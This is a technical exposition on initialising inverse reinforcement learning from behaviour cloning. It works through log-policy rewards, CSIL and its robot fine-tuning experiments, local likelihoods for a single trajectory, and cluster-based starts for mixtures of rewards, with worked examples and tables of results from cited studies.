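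If the inner loop is exact, starting from the cloned policy makes no difference. Soft value iteration computes the policy from the reward alone, so a reward of zero produces a uniform policy whatever the previous policy was.

A learner that improves its policy gradually moves away from the clone more slowly. In the two-action example, suppose again that the policy closes a tenth of the gap between its log-odds and θ in each iteration, while the reward takes steps of size 1. The policy starts as the clone, which picks Right 80 per cent of the time, and θ starts at zero. The gradient, 0.8 − p, is zero at first, so the reward doesn't change while the policy drifts towards an even choice. The gradient raises θ only once the policy has got worse. The policy falls to 68 per cent after nine iterations and is back at 80 per cent after about 25. A policy that starts at 50 per cent reaches 80 per cent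 after 15. The cloned start is slower because the gradient is zero when the policy matches the demonstrator, even though the reward is wrong.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, found the same problem in simulated robots. They started IQ-Learn and proximal point imitation learning (PPIL), a related method that learns a reward and a Q-function together, with a cloned policy and random rewards. Both methods quickly unlearned the cloned policy. On the walking and running tasks, performance dropped only slightly at first, but any advantage from cloning was negligible or temporary.

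An untrained critic, the network that estimates the Q-function, can do similar damage even when the reward is correct. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy that already succeeded in 98 per cent of trials on one task. PLD, one of the methods they compared, used a reward of −1 per step until success and needed about 300,000 environment steps to recover the original success rate. A good start therefore needs both a reward and value estimates that agree with the clone.

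### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

Let p(a | s) be the cloned policy, and define the log-policy reward as

r(s, a) = β log p(a | s)

The soft-optimal policy for this reward follows from the usual backward computation. At the last step, Q is just the reward, so

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp( log p(a | s) ) = β log Σₐ p(a | s) = β log 1 = 0

One step earlier, the expected value of the next state is zero, so Q again equals the reward and V is again zero. The same holds at every earlier step. Since V is zero everywhere, the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q/β), which equals p.

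In the two-action example, the clone picks Right 8 times in 10. With β at 1, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for Right and log 0.2 = −1.61 for Left. The difference is log 4, or 1.39, the value that the gradient fit approached, and calculating it this way takes no iterations. The calculation also gives the correct value estimates, since Q equals the reward and V is zero.

Setting V to zero everywhere in the previous section's formula for the rewards that fit a policy gives the log-policy reward. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the clone is exact, then in the states the demonstrator can reach, this reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping.

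The derivation never uses the transition probabilities, so the clone is soft-optimal for this reward in any environment with the same states and actions. The log-policy reward therefore loses the main advantage of a reward over a cloned policy. After the new bridge opens, the courier takes the river on 88 per cent of trips, but the log-policy reward still predicts 73 per cent.

The clone must also give every action a nonzero probability. If the demonstrator picked Right ten times out of ten, a clone made by counting would give Left a reward of minus infinity. The analyst therefore has to apply some smoothing, and the size of the penalty for Left depends on how much.

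### What is left to fit

Under the log-policy reward, the best soft return is zero, because V is zero in the starting state. A demonstration's return is β times the sum of its log-probabilities under the clone. The min-max loss is the first minus the average of the second:

min-max loss = − β × average over demonstrations of Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

This is β times the BC loss. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for policies with bounded log-probabilities, min-max IRL over the log-policy rewards of a policy class is equivalent to BC over that class, even with a finite dataset and random transitions. In the two-action example, the loss is 0.500 from the start, the lowest value the earlier fit approached.

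An exact clone, one that minimises the BC loss over all policies, therefore gives an unrestricted reward model an initial reward that already minimises the likelihood loss. The likelihood loss of any reward is the BC loss of its soft-optimal policy, so no other reward can do better on the same demonstrations. If the dynamics are deterministic, the min-max loss equals the likelihood loss up to the factor β, so it is also at its minimum. The reward fit then has no local minimum to escape. Cloning itself could still stop at a local minimum, since the BC loss is generally non-convex in a network's weights, but it has no inner loop and doesn't depend on exploration.

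When transitions are random, further fitting can lower the min-max loss while making the reward worse. In the example of the red and blue rooms, the log-policy reward is correctly zero in both, but the first min-max update raises the red room's reward.

A fit can improve on an exact clone in three ways. A restricted reward model can rule out patterns that the clone picked up from noise. New interaction with the environment can teach the learner where its actions lead outside the demonstrated states. Regularisation can change the clone's behaviour where there is little data. Further optimisation of the same loss over the same unrestricted rewards does not improve on the clone.

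### Passing the clone to a restricted reward

Suppose the analyst wants a reward g(s) that depends only on where the courier is. The log-policy reward also depends on which street the courier takes next. At the depot, it is −0.31 for the river and −1.31 for the hill. Fitting g directly to these numbers would assign the depot the average of the two values and lose the courier's preference for the river.

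The preference survives if the analyst fits the reward and a value function together, so that for every recorded state and action

β log p(a | s) ≈ g(s) + E[ V(s′) | s, a ] − V(s)

The fit chooses g and V to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. Two actions in the same state can now differ because they lead to states with different values. In the courier example, each junction has only one way on, so the log-probability of the second leg is zero and each junction's value equals its reward. The two equations at the depot then give the river junction a reward 1 higher than the hill junction's, which is the true difference between the routes. Adding the same constant to both rewards would fit the data equally well, because every route passes through exactly one of the junctions.

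Any parametric reward r(s, a; θ) can replace g. Suppose the river legs are 2 and 1 km long, the hill legs are 1 and 3 km, and the reward is −w per kilometre, with a true w of 1. A least-squares fit of this reward directly to the log-policy gives w = 0.13, at which the courier would take the river only 53 per cent of the time. Fitting w together with the values gives exactly 1, and with that weight the analyst also predicts the correct 88 per cent after the bridge opens. Here, no two values of w give rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so the clone is enough to determine the reward.

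When the reward is linear in θ and every state has its own value, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, with no inner loop and no bad local minima. If transitions are random and the analyst replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of a single sampled next state, the squared error also penalises differences in value between the possible next states, which makes V too flat. A separate network that estimates the expected value, like the one in Kang's method, would avoid this. Watson and colleagues mention that additional networks could recover an unshaped reward from a clone, but don't do this in their own method.

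A restricted reward often can't reproduce the clone exactly. A state-only reward, for instance, gives equal probability to two streets that lead to the same junction, even if the courier always takes the quieter one. The fitted V is then not the true soft value, and the fitted reward need not minimise either IRL loss, so it serves as a starting point for the outer loop. With a neural network, a better start could lead to a better minimum. But the guarantees for wide networks assume a random start, and a small error in the least-squares fit doesn't prove that the best minimum is nearby.

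### Building reward features from a clone

In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) use a clone to construct the reward features themselves. Their method needs no hand-designed features, no model of the transitions and no inner loop. It relies on the fact that if a policy is the best in its class, a small change to its parameters has no first-order effect on its expected return. The method has four steps:

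1. Fit a parametric policy to the demonstrations by BC.
2. Find the Q-functions on the recorded states and actions for which the gradient of the return with respect to the policy parameters is zero. This condition is linear in Q, so a standard matrix decomposition gives a set of basis functions for all the solutions.
3. Subtract from each basis function its average under the policy in each state. The results are the reward features.
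4. Choose the combination of features under which the return falls most sharply when the policy parameters move away from the clone.

A zero gradient doesn't distinguish the best policy from the worst. For example, if a driver's steering angles follow a normal distribution around a cloned average, a reward that peaks at this average and a reward that is lowest there can both give a zero gradient. The second derivatives separate the two cases, since the return curves downwards in every direction around a peak. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends the approach to skills that last several steps, describes a way to filter features that takes less computation. It keeps only the features whose matrix of second derivatives is negative definite, which means the return curves downwards in this way, and uses the sum of each matrix's diagonal entries to set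 the weights.

The clone leaves a large space of rewards to choose from. For a finite environment, Metelli and colleagues show that the dimension of the space of compatible Q-functions is at least the number of state-action pairs minus the number of policy parameters. With 100 states, four actions and a policy with 10 parameters, at least 390 of the 400 dimensions remain. Even the most flexible policy leaves 100 dimensions, one for each state, which is the same freedom that potential shaping allows. A policy with more parameters leaves fewer candidate rewards, but the reward may overfit to the clone's details.

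Compatible reward IRL treats a noisy demonstrator very differently than the log-policy reward does. The return it differentiates has no entropy bonus, so a policy that mixes two actions can be optimal only if they are equally good. If the two-action policy has a free parameter for the probability of Right, the only compatible rewards are those that give Left and Right equal value, whereas the log-policy reward is log 4 higher for Right. Compatible reward IRL therefore suits continuous actions that scatter around one good choice better than it suits action frequencies that reveal the strength of a preference.

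Metelli (2017), in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, reports that new policies were learned faster with the recovered reward than with the true one. The test environments were a taxi grid, a linear control problem and a car on a hill. The third step turns the reward into an advantage, which immediately shows how good an action is in the long run. With the true reward, the learner has to discover this, so faster learning doesn't mean that the recovered reward is more accurate.

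### Measuring the reward against a prior

Watson and colleagues' method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), uses the clone to initialise the policy, the reward and the critic together. Its reward compares the clone with a prior policy p₀, which is usually uniform over the actions:

r(s, a) = α log( p(a | s) / p₀(a | s) )

The positive number α scales the reward. In a state where the clone gives the demonstrated action a higher probability than the prior does, that action has a positive reward, and actions with a lower probability under the clone than under the prior have negative rewards. In an unfamiliar state, the clone should equal the prior, so every action has a reward of zero.

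For the clone to be optimal, the learner has to maximise expected return minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from the same prior. This penalty replaces the entropy bonus, and the equations for the soft-optimal policy become

V(s) = α log Σₐ p₀(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / α )

π(a | s) = p₀(a | s) exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / α )

At the last step, p₀ × exp(r/α) = p₀ × p/p₀ = p. These probabilities add up to one, so V is zero and the optimal policy is the clone. The argument for earlier steps is the same as before.

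The prior no longer cancels with a different regulariser. Suppose the prior picks Right 60 per cent of the time and the clone 80 per cent, with α at 1. The rewards are log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for Right and log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for Left. The optimal policy picks Right 80 per cent of the time when the penalty is the divergence from this prior, but only 73 per cent of the time with a plain entropy bonus. The two regularisers give the same policy when the prior is uniform, because the divergence from a uniform prior is a constant minus the entropy.

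### How fine-tuning changes the clone

If the learner uses the same prior and α, fine-tuning does nothing, because the clone is already optimal. Watson and colleagues therefore weight the divergence penalty by a smaller β. The learner then chooses the clone's preferred actions more often, and the state values are no longer all zero.

For example, let α be 1, β be 0.5 and the prior be uniform over two actions. With one step left, a state in which the clone picks one action 80 per cent of the time has a soft value of 0.5 × log(0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4²) = 0.15. An unfamiliar state, where the clone equals the prior, has a value of zero. This difference gives a learner that has strayed from the demonstrations an incentive to return to familiar states. If β equalled α, both values would be zero and the incentive would disappear.

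The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the clone on the demonstrations, stopping early or using a penalty to keep it from becoming too certain.
2. Initialise the reward as α log(p/p₀).
3. Train the critic on the demonstrations with this reward.
4. Improve the policy by soft actor-critic in the environment, while continuing to adjust the reward.

In the last step, the reward update raises the reward on the demonstrations and lowers it on the learner's own experience, as in min-max IRL. It also includes a correction that pulls the reward towards zero on that experience. The clone thus initialises an outer loop that keeps running.

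Watson and colleagues also connect the regularised cloning in step 1 to min-max IRL. They prove that the cloning objective is, up to scale and a constant, a lower bound on an IRL objective, so keeping the clone close to the prior partly serves the same purpose as the learner's experience in IRL. They use the bound to motivate the method, but note that its tightness is hard to judge.

Penalising divergence from the uniform prior, as in the theory, led to unstable policies, so in practice Watson and colleagues penalise divergence from the clone instead. The reward still compares the clone with the uniform prior. In the two-action example with α and β both at 1, the optimal policy would pick Right 94 per cent of the time instead of 80, because the reward and the penalty both favour the clone's choice. The clone is therefore no longer exactly optimal for the problem the learner solves. This does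 little harm when the aim is to imitate a skilled robot controller, but it would distort an estimate of how strongly a demonstrator prefers one action.

### Experiments with CSIL

Watson and colleagues first tested on small grids with known dynamics to avoid the difficulties of approximation. The dense grid has several goals and starts the agent anywhere. The sparse grid has a single start, a single goal and a forbidden state. They trained every policy without wind, then tested it both without wind and with wind, a random disturbance that pushed the agent off course. The table gives average returns.

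| Method | Dense | Dense, windy | Sparse | Sparse, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.251 | 0.111 | 1.131 | 0.036 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| Classifier | 0.249 | 0.103 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| CSIL | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| Demonstrator | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |

On the sparse grid, BC matches the demonstrator perfectly until wind blows the agent into states that the demonstrations don't cover. CSIL recovers most of the lost return by planning a way back. The classifier does equally well, even though its reward only separates demonstrated states and actions from all others. The benefit in this test comes from returning to demonstrated states, and the exact size of the log-probabilities seems to add little.

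On the standard walking and running tasks, CSIL came close to the best of the other imitation methods for each task and number of demonstrations. Its advantage was clearer on tasks where a simulated hand with 27 action dimensions must open a door or use a hammer. Methods that train a reward and a policy against each other were unstable on these tasks, while CSIL matched or improved on the cloned policy it started from. CSIL did badly on Humanoid, even with 200 demonstrations, because BC gives a poor starting policy there.

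Watson and colleagues also tested CSIL on human demonstrations of a robot arm lifting a block, placing a can and fitting a square nut. CSIL needed up to 200 demonstrations to solve these tasks adequately. When it learned from camera images, it solved the easier tasks but not the nut task, which its cloned policy couldn't solve either.

The experiments that removed one component at a time give a better idea of what the initial reward contributes:

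- Without cloning first, CSIL failed on every walking and running task. Watson and colleagues caution that they had chosen the settings for reward learning on the assumption of a good start, so this doesn't prove that no reward could be learned from scratch.
- Pre-training the critic helped only a little.
- Adjusting the reward during fine-tuning was crucial when there were few demonstrations.
- Giving IQ-Learn and PPIL a cloned policy, CSIL's network design and a penalty for leaving the clone improved both methods on the harder tasks, but they remained less stable than CSIL.

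Another test replaced the reward with a constant. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, a reward of +1 per step was enough to solve the task. On block lifting, where success ends the episode, a reward of −1 per step was enough. Constant rewards were not enough on Walker or the nut task. A high return on Hopper or block lifting is therefore weak evidence that the log-policy reward captured anything about the demonstrator, since the rule that ends the episode provides part of the information.

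### Fine-tuning large behaviour models

Scherer and colleagues applied the idea to pi-0.5, a large behaviour model, meaning a robot policy with billions of parameters that takes camera images and language instructions as input. They trained it on 200 demonstrations per task, then froze it because reinforcement learning on the whole network would take too much computation. They cloned a much smaller policy from the same demonstrations and built the log-policy reward from this clone.

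During fine-tuning, the robot executes the average of the large model's and the small policy's actions. The large model plans ten actions at a time, while the small policy responds to every new observation. Reinforcement learning changes only the small policy and its critic. CSIL++ is a version of CSIL with updated critic and image networks.

The experiments covered six simulated manipulation tasks, with five runs per task and about 500,000 environment steps per run. The table gives median success rates. ResFit uses a reward for success, rather than a learned reward, to learn a correction that it adds to the large model's action. XQC is a reinforcement learning method that here starts from the same small clone and stored data as CSIL++, and also averages the actions.

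| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5, 2,000 demonstrations | CSIL++ | ResFit | XQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | – | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 76% | 80% | 94% | 10% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 54% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 12% |

CSIL++ is the only fine-tuning method whose median is at least as high as the original model's on every task. Its biggest gain is on Threading, which requires a precise insertion. The abstract reports success rates of at least 90 per cent on five tasks, but the detailed results for this version show only four, and pi-0.5 already exceeded 90 per cent on one of these. ResFit does better than CSIL++ on Mug Cleanup. Its median on Threading is zero, but its runs vary widely, with an upper quartile of 96 per cent.

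XQC's collapse shows that a cloned policy is of little use without a matching objective. It doesn't isolate the effect of the learned reward, however, because XQC also lacks CSIL++'s penalty for moving away from the clone. Scherer and colleagues note that DICE-RL, a concurrent method by Sun and Song, uses such a penalty to avoid unlearning, without a learned reward. They estimate that their method needs about a third as many samples as DICE-RL on image-based tasks. The penalty may therefore preserve the skill, and the learned reward may mainly speed up improvement.

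Besides demonstrations, CSIL++ also uses information about success from how episodes end, although the baselines have the same information. The simulator ends an episode when the task succeeds, and CSIL++ shifts the learned rewards to make them all negative, so the policy can improve its return by finishing sooner. Without the shift, positive rewards could encourage the robot to hover near the goal and keep collecting them.

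Adding the small policy's output to the large model's action as a correction, instead of averaging the two, lowered the success rate from 98 to 78 per cent on Coffee and from 80 to 66 per cent on Mug Cleanup, but raised it slightly, to 94 per cent, on Threading. According to the team, the corrections in the demonstrations mostly reflect the large model's approximation errors, so a policy cloned from them captures little of the skill. In their comparison, the reward built from whole actions separated the demonstrations from the learner's own attempts much more clearly than the reward built from corrections.

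On a real robot arm pushing a sliding cube along a track, CSIL++ became nearly perfect within 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. Training pi-0.5 on 50,000 additional demonstration samples instead gave a success rate of about 50 per cent. In simulation, adding demonstrations worked better for Nut Assembly, a long task on which CSIL++ made almost no progress.

### What the reward inherits from the clone

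A log-policy reward encodes the clone's mistakes as preferences. If the demonstrators hesitate before grasping an object, the clone learns to hesitate, and the reward favours hesitation. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Watson and colleagues' reply concerns a different error. A clone trained on a single demonstration often fails because it drifts into states absent from that demonstration, and CSIL solved several tasks starting from such a clone. Interaction can correct this drift because the reward on the demonstrated path is still right, but it can't correct bad choices on the path itself, and CSIL failed on the image-based nut task even though the clone had plenty of demonstrations.

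The log-policy reward also includes the long-term consequences that actions had in the old environment. The courier's clone takes the river street because of what lies beyond the first junction, but the reward assigns that value to the street itself. Watson and colleagues accept this limitation because someone teaching one robot one task rarely has the demonstrations from a second environment that would remove it. This is reasonable if the robot stays in the same environment. For an analyst who wants to know the demonstrator's goal, the log-policy reward by itself adds nothing to the clone.

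Far from the demonstrations, the reward depends on how the policy network extrapolates. An ordinary network may become extremely confident about an arbitrary action there, which produces a large and meaningless reward. When Watson and colleagues tried such a network, the rewards varied so much that training broke down numerically and they couldn't complete the comparison. They instead use a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions, designed to return to the prior away from the data. It does so only approximately, so they also use the learner's experience to lower stray rewards that the learner might otherwise exploit.

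Assigning zero reward to unfamiliar states is still an assumption. It makes the learner return to the demonstrated states, which is sensible for a robot that has slipped off course. But a new park may be missing from the courier's recorded deliveries only because it opened after the last one. The log-policy reward would draw the learner back to the recorded streets, even if the courier would have preferred the park.

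## Starting from one recent trajectory or from clusters of trajectories

The log-policy reward needs a clone, and a clone needs enough demonstrations to show how the demonstrator's choices vary. A cheaper start is to choose reward parameters that make a single trajectory likely, usually the latest one, and then continue the fit on all the demonstrations. The analyst needs a reward model, the demonstrations in time order, default values for the parameters θ and a model of the environment. The procedure is then:

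1. Take the latest complete trajectory and set aside the one before it.
2. Starting from the default values, minimise the negative log-likelihood of the latest trajectory plus a penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance between θ and the defaults.
3. Stop when the likelihood of the trajectory set aside no longer rises.
4. Drop the penalty and continue the outer loop from this θ on all the demonstrations, until the loss on held-out demonstrations stops falling.

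Direct tests of this procedure are hard to find. Several published methods resemble it, but they deal with scarce or streaming data rather than the choice of a starting point. ML-IRL, the single-loop method that Chen and colleagues compared with PIRO, uses one demonstration for each reward update, but *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) treats the initial reward parameters as an input and offers no special way of choosing them. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) updates the reward after every new observation, so its first estimates rest on very little data, and it proves convergence only to a local optimum. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) chooses each step size so that the features of the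 learned behaviour stay close to those of the demonstrated trajectory.

### The likelihood of a single trajectory

Using one trajectory shrinks the dataset but not the planning problem. With deterministic dynamics and β = 1, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. To get the probability itself, the analyst has to divide that exponential by the sum of the exponentials for every trajectory the demonstrator could have followed, and this sum depends on the whole environment.

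Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid computing it by approximating the return near the recorded trajectory. Let u be the list of all the actions in the trajectory, d numbers in all, and let r(u) be the return. The gradient g holds the first derivatives of the return with respect to the actions, and the Hessian H holds the second derivatives. A quadratic approximation of the return turns the total into a Gaussian integral with a known value, and the log-likelihood becomes

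log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where |−H| is the determinant of −H. The first term is minus the return that the demonstrator missed by not moving to the top of the local quadratic peak. It is zero if the trajectory is already at the top. The second term is larger for a sharper peak, because small changes to the actions would then have cost the demonstrator more.

With one action and the reward r(u) = −k(u − c)²/2, the peak is at c and the positive number k sets how sharp it is. The gradient is −k(u − c) and the Hessian is −k, so the formula gives

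log P(u) = −k(u − c)²/2 + ½ log k − ½ log 2π

This is the log-density of a Gaussian with mean c and variance 1/k. It is exact here because the reward is quadratic. For k = 4, c = 2 and an action of 2.5, the three terms are −0.5, 0.69 and −0.92, which add up to −0.73.

For a longer trajectory, most of the computation is solving a linear system with H, which takes time proportional to the cube of d. Levine and Koltun make this time proportional to the number of steps by ignoring the curvature of the dynamics. The method requires derivatives of the dynamics and the reward features along the recorded path, but no policy for the rest of the environment. It therefore suits the line a courier takes through a bend, but not a choice between streets, which has no derivative. It also assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed horizon.

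### Local peaks and distant ones

The approximation requires only that the demonstrator be locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the actions would raise the return. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A method that assumes global planning would have to attribute the route to the driver's preferences.

They tested this on a plane with one region of high reward surrounded by four pits. Each method learned from between 4 and 64 examples and was scored by the true return lost when planning with the learned reward from 32 new starting positions. When the examples were only locally optimal, the local method converged to the correct policy, while maximum entropy IRL did not, however many examples it had. On a simulated driving task, sixteen 13-second examples were enough to reproduce an aggressive driver's average speed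 (158.1 km/h against 158.2 for the person). The match was worse for a tailgating driver (97.5 km/h against 115.3). These tests used the local likelihood on its own, with several examples, rather than to initialise another fit.

The approximation can produce a bad starting point if the demonstrator did compare distant options. Suppose the return has a second peak, far from the recorded action, that is equally wide but 5 units higher. The local formula gives the same likelihood as if this peak did not exist. Under the exact formula, the demonstrator would have had only about a 1 in 150 chance of choosing the lower peak, so switching to the exact formula raises the loss by about 5. Such a demonstrator's choice of the lower peak is strong evidence against the reward, and the local formula leaves that evidence out.

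The local likelihood also needs a valid initial point, because its formula is undefined when the trajectory lies in a valley of the return instead of on a peak. Levine and Koltun report that finding such a point is not trivial. For linear rewards, they add a dummy feature that contributes nothing to g and subtracts a multiple of the identity matrix from H. They double its weight until every example lies on a peak, then gradually force the weight back to zero during the fit. In the one-action case with k = −3, weights of 1 and 2 are too small, but a weight of 4 gives a total sharpness of 1, so the fit can begin.

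### How much one trajectory can determine

If the data contain only one action, the one-action fit sets c equal to that action, and the likelihood then grows without limit as k grows. Two recorded actions, 1 and 3, would instead give c = 2 and k = 1. A long trajectory has the same problem as a single action whenever some reward in the model places it exactly on a peak, because multiplying that reward by a larger number always sharpens the peak. The second step of the procedure therefore needs a penalty.

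How well the penalty works depends on the default values. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from one trajectory while it is still in progress, and they train the default values on 50 related tasks in the same environment. They update the policy and the reward once for each new state and action. Their robots had to hold a target speed, and the score is minus the total deviation from that speed over 1,000 steps. In the stock task, an investor with an unknown tolerance for risk traded 30 shares for a year. The table gives average scores over ten test tasks.

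| Task | No prior | Prior | Prior, whole trajectory at once | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −387 | −215 | −209 | −182 |
| Walker | −892 | −655 | −648 | −634 |
| Hopper | −670 | −477 | −456 | −422 |
| Stock market | 257 | 387 | 390 | 403 |

Only with the prior was one trajectory enough to come close to the demonstrator. But the tests favoured the prior, because the target speeds lay between 1.5 and 2.0, near the middle of the 0 to 3 range covered by the related tasks. The investors' risk thresholds were also near the middle of their training range. A demonstrator with an unusual goal would be a harder test. Liu and Zhu also use the prior both as the starting value and as a penalty throughout the fit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting value.

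Liu and Zhu also explain why the procedure should use a complete trajectory. If the analyst compares an unfinished trajectory with an equally short run of the policy, the fit treats the latest step as the last and ignores whatever the demonstrator was heading for. With the prior, this simple version scored −548 on Half-Cheetah even after the whole trajectory had arrived. Liu and Zhu instead complete the trajectory with the current policy and compare it with a full run. In a simulated building where a gunman walked to a target in 140 steps, the learned reward precisely located the target after 80 steps.

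### When the demonstrator is still learning

An analyst might prefer the latest trajectory because the demonstrator is still improving. Suppose a learner in the two-action example makes ten choices a day and picks Right five, six, seven and then eight times. Pooling the four days gives a rate of 65 per cent and a reward of 0.62 for Right, whereas the last day alone gives 1.39. If the learner eventually settles at 90 per cent, the reward that explains its final behaviour is 2.20. The last day's estimate is closer to this value than the pooled estimate is, but it is still too low.

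Starting from the last day doesn't help if the analyst then fits to all four days equally. The pooled loss is convex in this example, so the fit ends at 0.62 from any starting point. To keep the benefit, the analyst has to give older trajectories less weight in the main fit too, or model how the demonstrator learns.

Modelling how the agent learns makes its old trajectories useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that the agent moves its policy parameters along the gradient of its return, and recovers the reward from the sequence of policies. An analyst can also treat old policies as weaker demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) allows only rewards under which each weaker agent falls short of the optimal one by no more than a known amount. But an analyst rarely knows that amount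 for an old policy, and the method also needs an optimal agent for comparison.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, extend Ramponi's approach to neural rewards and to agents whose policy parameters the analyst can't see. They assume that the agent learns by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more probable. In their version, the step taken after action aₜ is

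change in policy parameters = α γᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α is the learning rate, γ the discount factor and R(sₜ₊₁) the reward in the next state. If the analyst knew the policy before and after the step, the reward would be the only unknown. Sivakumar and colleagues estimate the policies by cloning:

1. Divide the 5,000 recorded trajectories, of 15 steps each, into 333 bundles of 15 neighbouring trajectories.
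2. Clone a policy from each bundle, starting from the previous bundle's clone.
3. Train a reward network so that the update formula reproduces the change from each clone to the next. Only the last layer of the clones' weights enters this comparison, because different weights in the earlier layers can produce the same policy.

A larger bundle gives each clone more data but mixes policies that differ more. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the policies of successive trajectories, B the bundle size and T the number of steps in each. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the clone, as an estimate of the bundle's first policy, by

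4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term shrinks as the bundle grows, while the other two increase. But the bound can't justify the bundle size in their experiment. With γ at 0.999 and B at 15, the first term is about 56,000ε, and the squared error can't exceed 1, so ε would have to be below 0.000018. At that rate, the probability of any action could change by at most 9 percentage points over all 5,000 trajectories, which is too little for an agent that learns a task from scratch.

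The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 20 in the far corner and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. A new policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the agent's own policy. The agent's network had 16 hidden units. Clones with 8 or 24 units did equally well, but the return fell to 46.9 with 32 units and to 52.2 with three layers instead of two. An analyst who doesn't know the agent's architecture could therefore recover a worse reward without noticing. Estimates varied most between runs in rarely visited squares.

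The general shape of the reward began to appear with only the first 50 bundles, or 15 per cent of the data, so early trajectories carry information about the reward even though they come from an outdated policy. Sivakumar and colleagues give no score for this test, and they report no returns for a reward fitted to the latest bundle alone or to all the data pooled. Their update formula uses only the next reward, whereas standard REINFORCE uses the whole return that follows an action. If the agent learns in the standard way, the method could mistake the long-term value of a state for its reward.

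### Clusters as a start for several rewards

The latest trajectory may also be unusual because the records mix several goals. A courier might hurry on some days and avoid hills on others. In that case, an analyst can fit a mixture of K rewards, each with its own share of the demonstrations. The usual method is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing the probability that each demonstration came from each reward and refitting every reward to the demonstrations weighted by those probabilities.

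EM can get stuck in a poor grouping. With three kinds of day, two of the rewards may split the hurried days while the third averages the other two kinds. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) try to avoid this by grouping the demonstrations before fitting any rewards. They sum each trajectory's discounted features and cluster the totals. Each cluster's share of the data becomes the starting weight of one reward. They test two starting points for that reward's parameters, the cluster's average feature totals and a maximum likelihood fit to the cluster alone. The maximum likelihood fit is the procedure from the beginning of this section, applied to a cluster instead of a single trajectory.

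Their main test used randomly generated grids with three kinds of terrain. Each demonstrator crossed the grid from bottom to top and preferred one kind, with a penalty of 1 per step on that kind and 10 per step on the others. The training data were 100 unlabelled demonstrations, and every move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. The table gives averages over 100 grids. The held-out loss is the negative log-likelihood of 100 new demonstrations. The grouping error is zero for a perfect grouping and about one for a random one. The lost return is the return the demonstrators would lose by following the learned rewards, when learned and true rewards are paired as favourably as possible.

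| Start | EM iterations | Seconds | Held-out loss | Grouping error | Lost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, likelihood fit | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels given | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The cluster starts did about as well as a fit given the true labels. Compared with a random start, the likelihood start cut the lost return by 45 per cent and the grouping error by 77 per cent, although Snoswell and colleagues report a 90 per cent cut in grouping error. The held-out losses are close and their confidence intervals largely overlap, so an analyst who looked only at the loss would have had little reason to reject the worse rewards.

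Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the problem has many local minima with nearly equal loss. That is plausible, but the minima come from the unknown grouping of trajectories, not from the reward model. The study uses linear rewards and Ziebart's 2008 formula, so the loss for a single reward is convex even when transitions are random. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a good initialisation helps a single neural reward.

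Their theorem also proves less than its wording suggests. It shows that the average-features start is "near-optimal" if the clusters are well separated, but "near-optimal" here means that the next EM iteration would hardly change the grouping. A start next to a poor local minimum would also meet that definition.

The advantage was smaller on other problems. In a dataset of taxi trips in Porto, with 292,604 road segments, the likelihood start needed 1.2 iterations on average, compared with 3.3 for the random start, and saved about 130 minutes. But the held-out losses were almost the same (305.6 and 305.4), and the learned rewards were largely similar across starts. The average-features start was slower than the random one, which Snoswell and colleagues attribute to overlapping clusters. In a puddle world with two goals, where the method was told which agent had produced each trajectory, clustering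 gave no statistically significant improvement.

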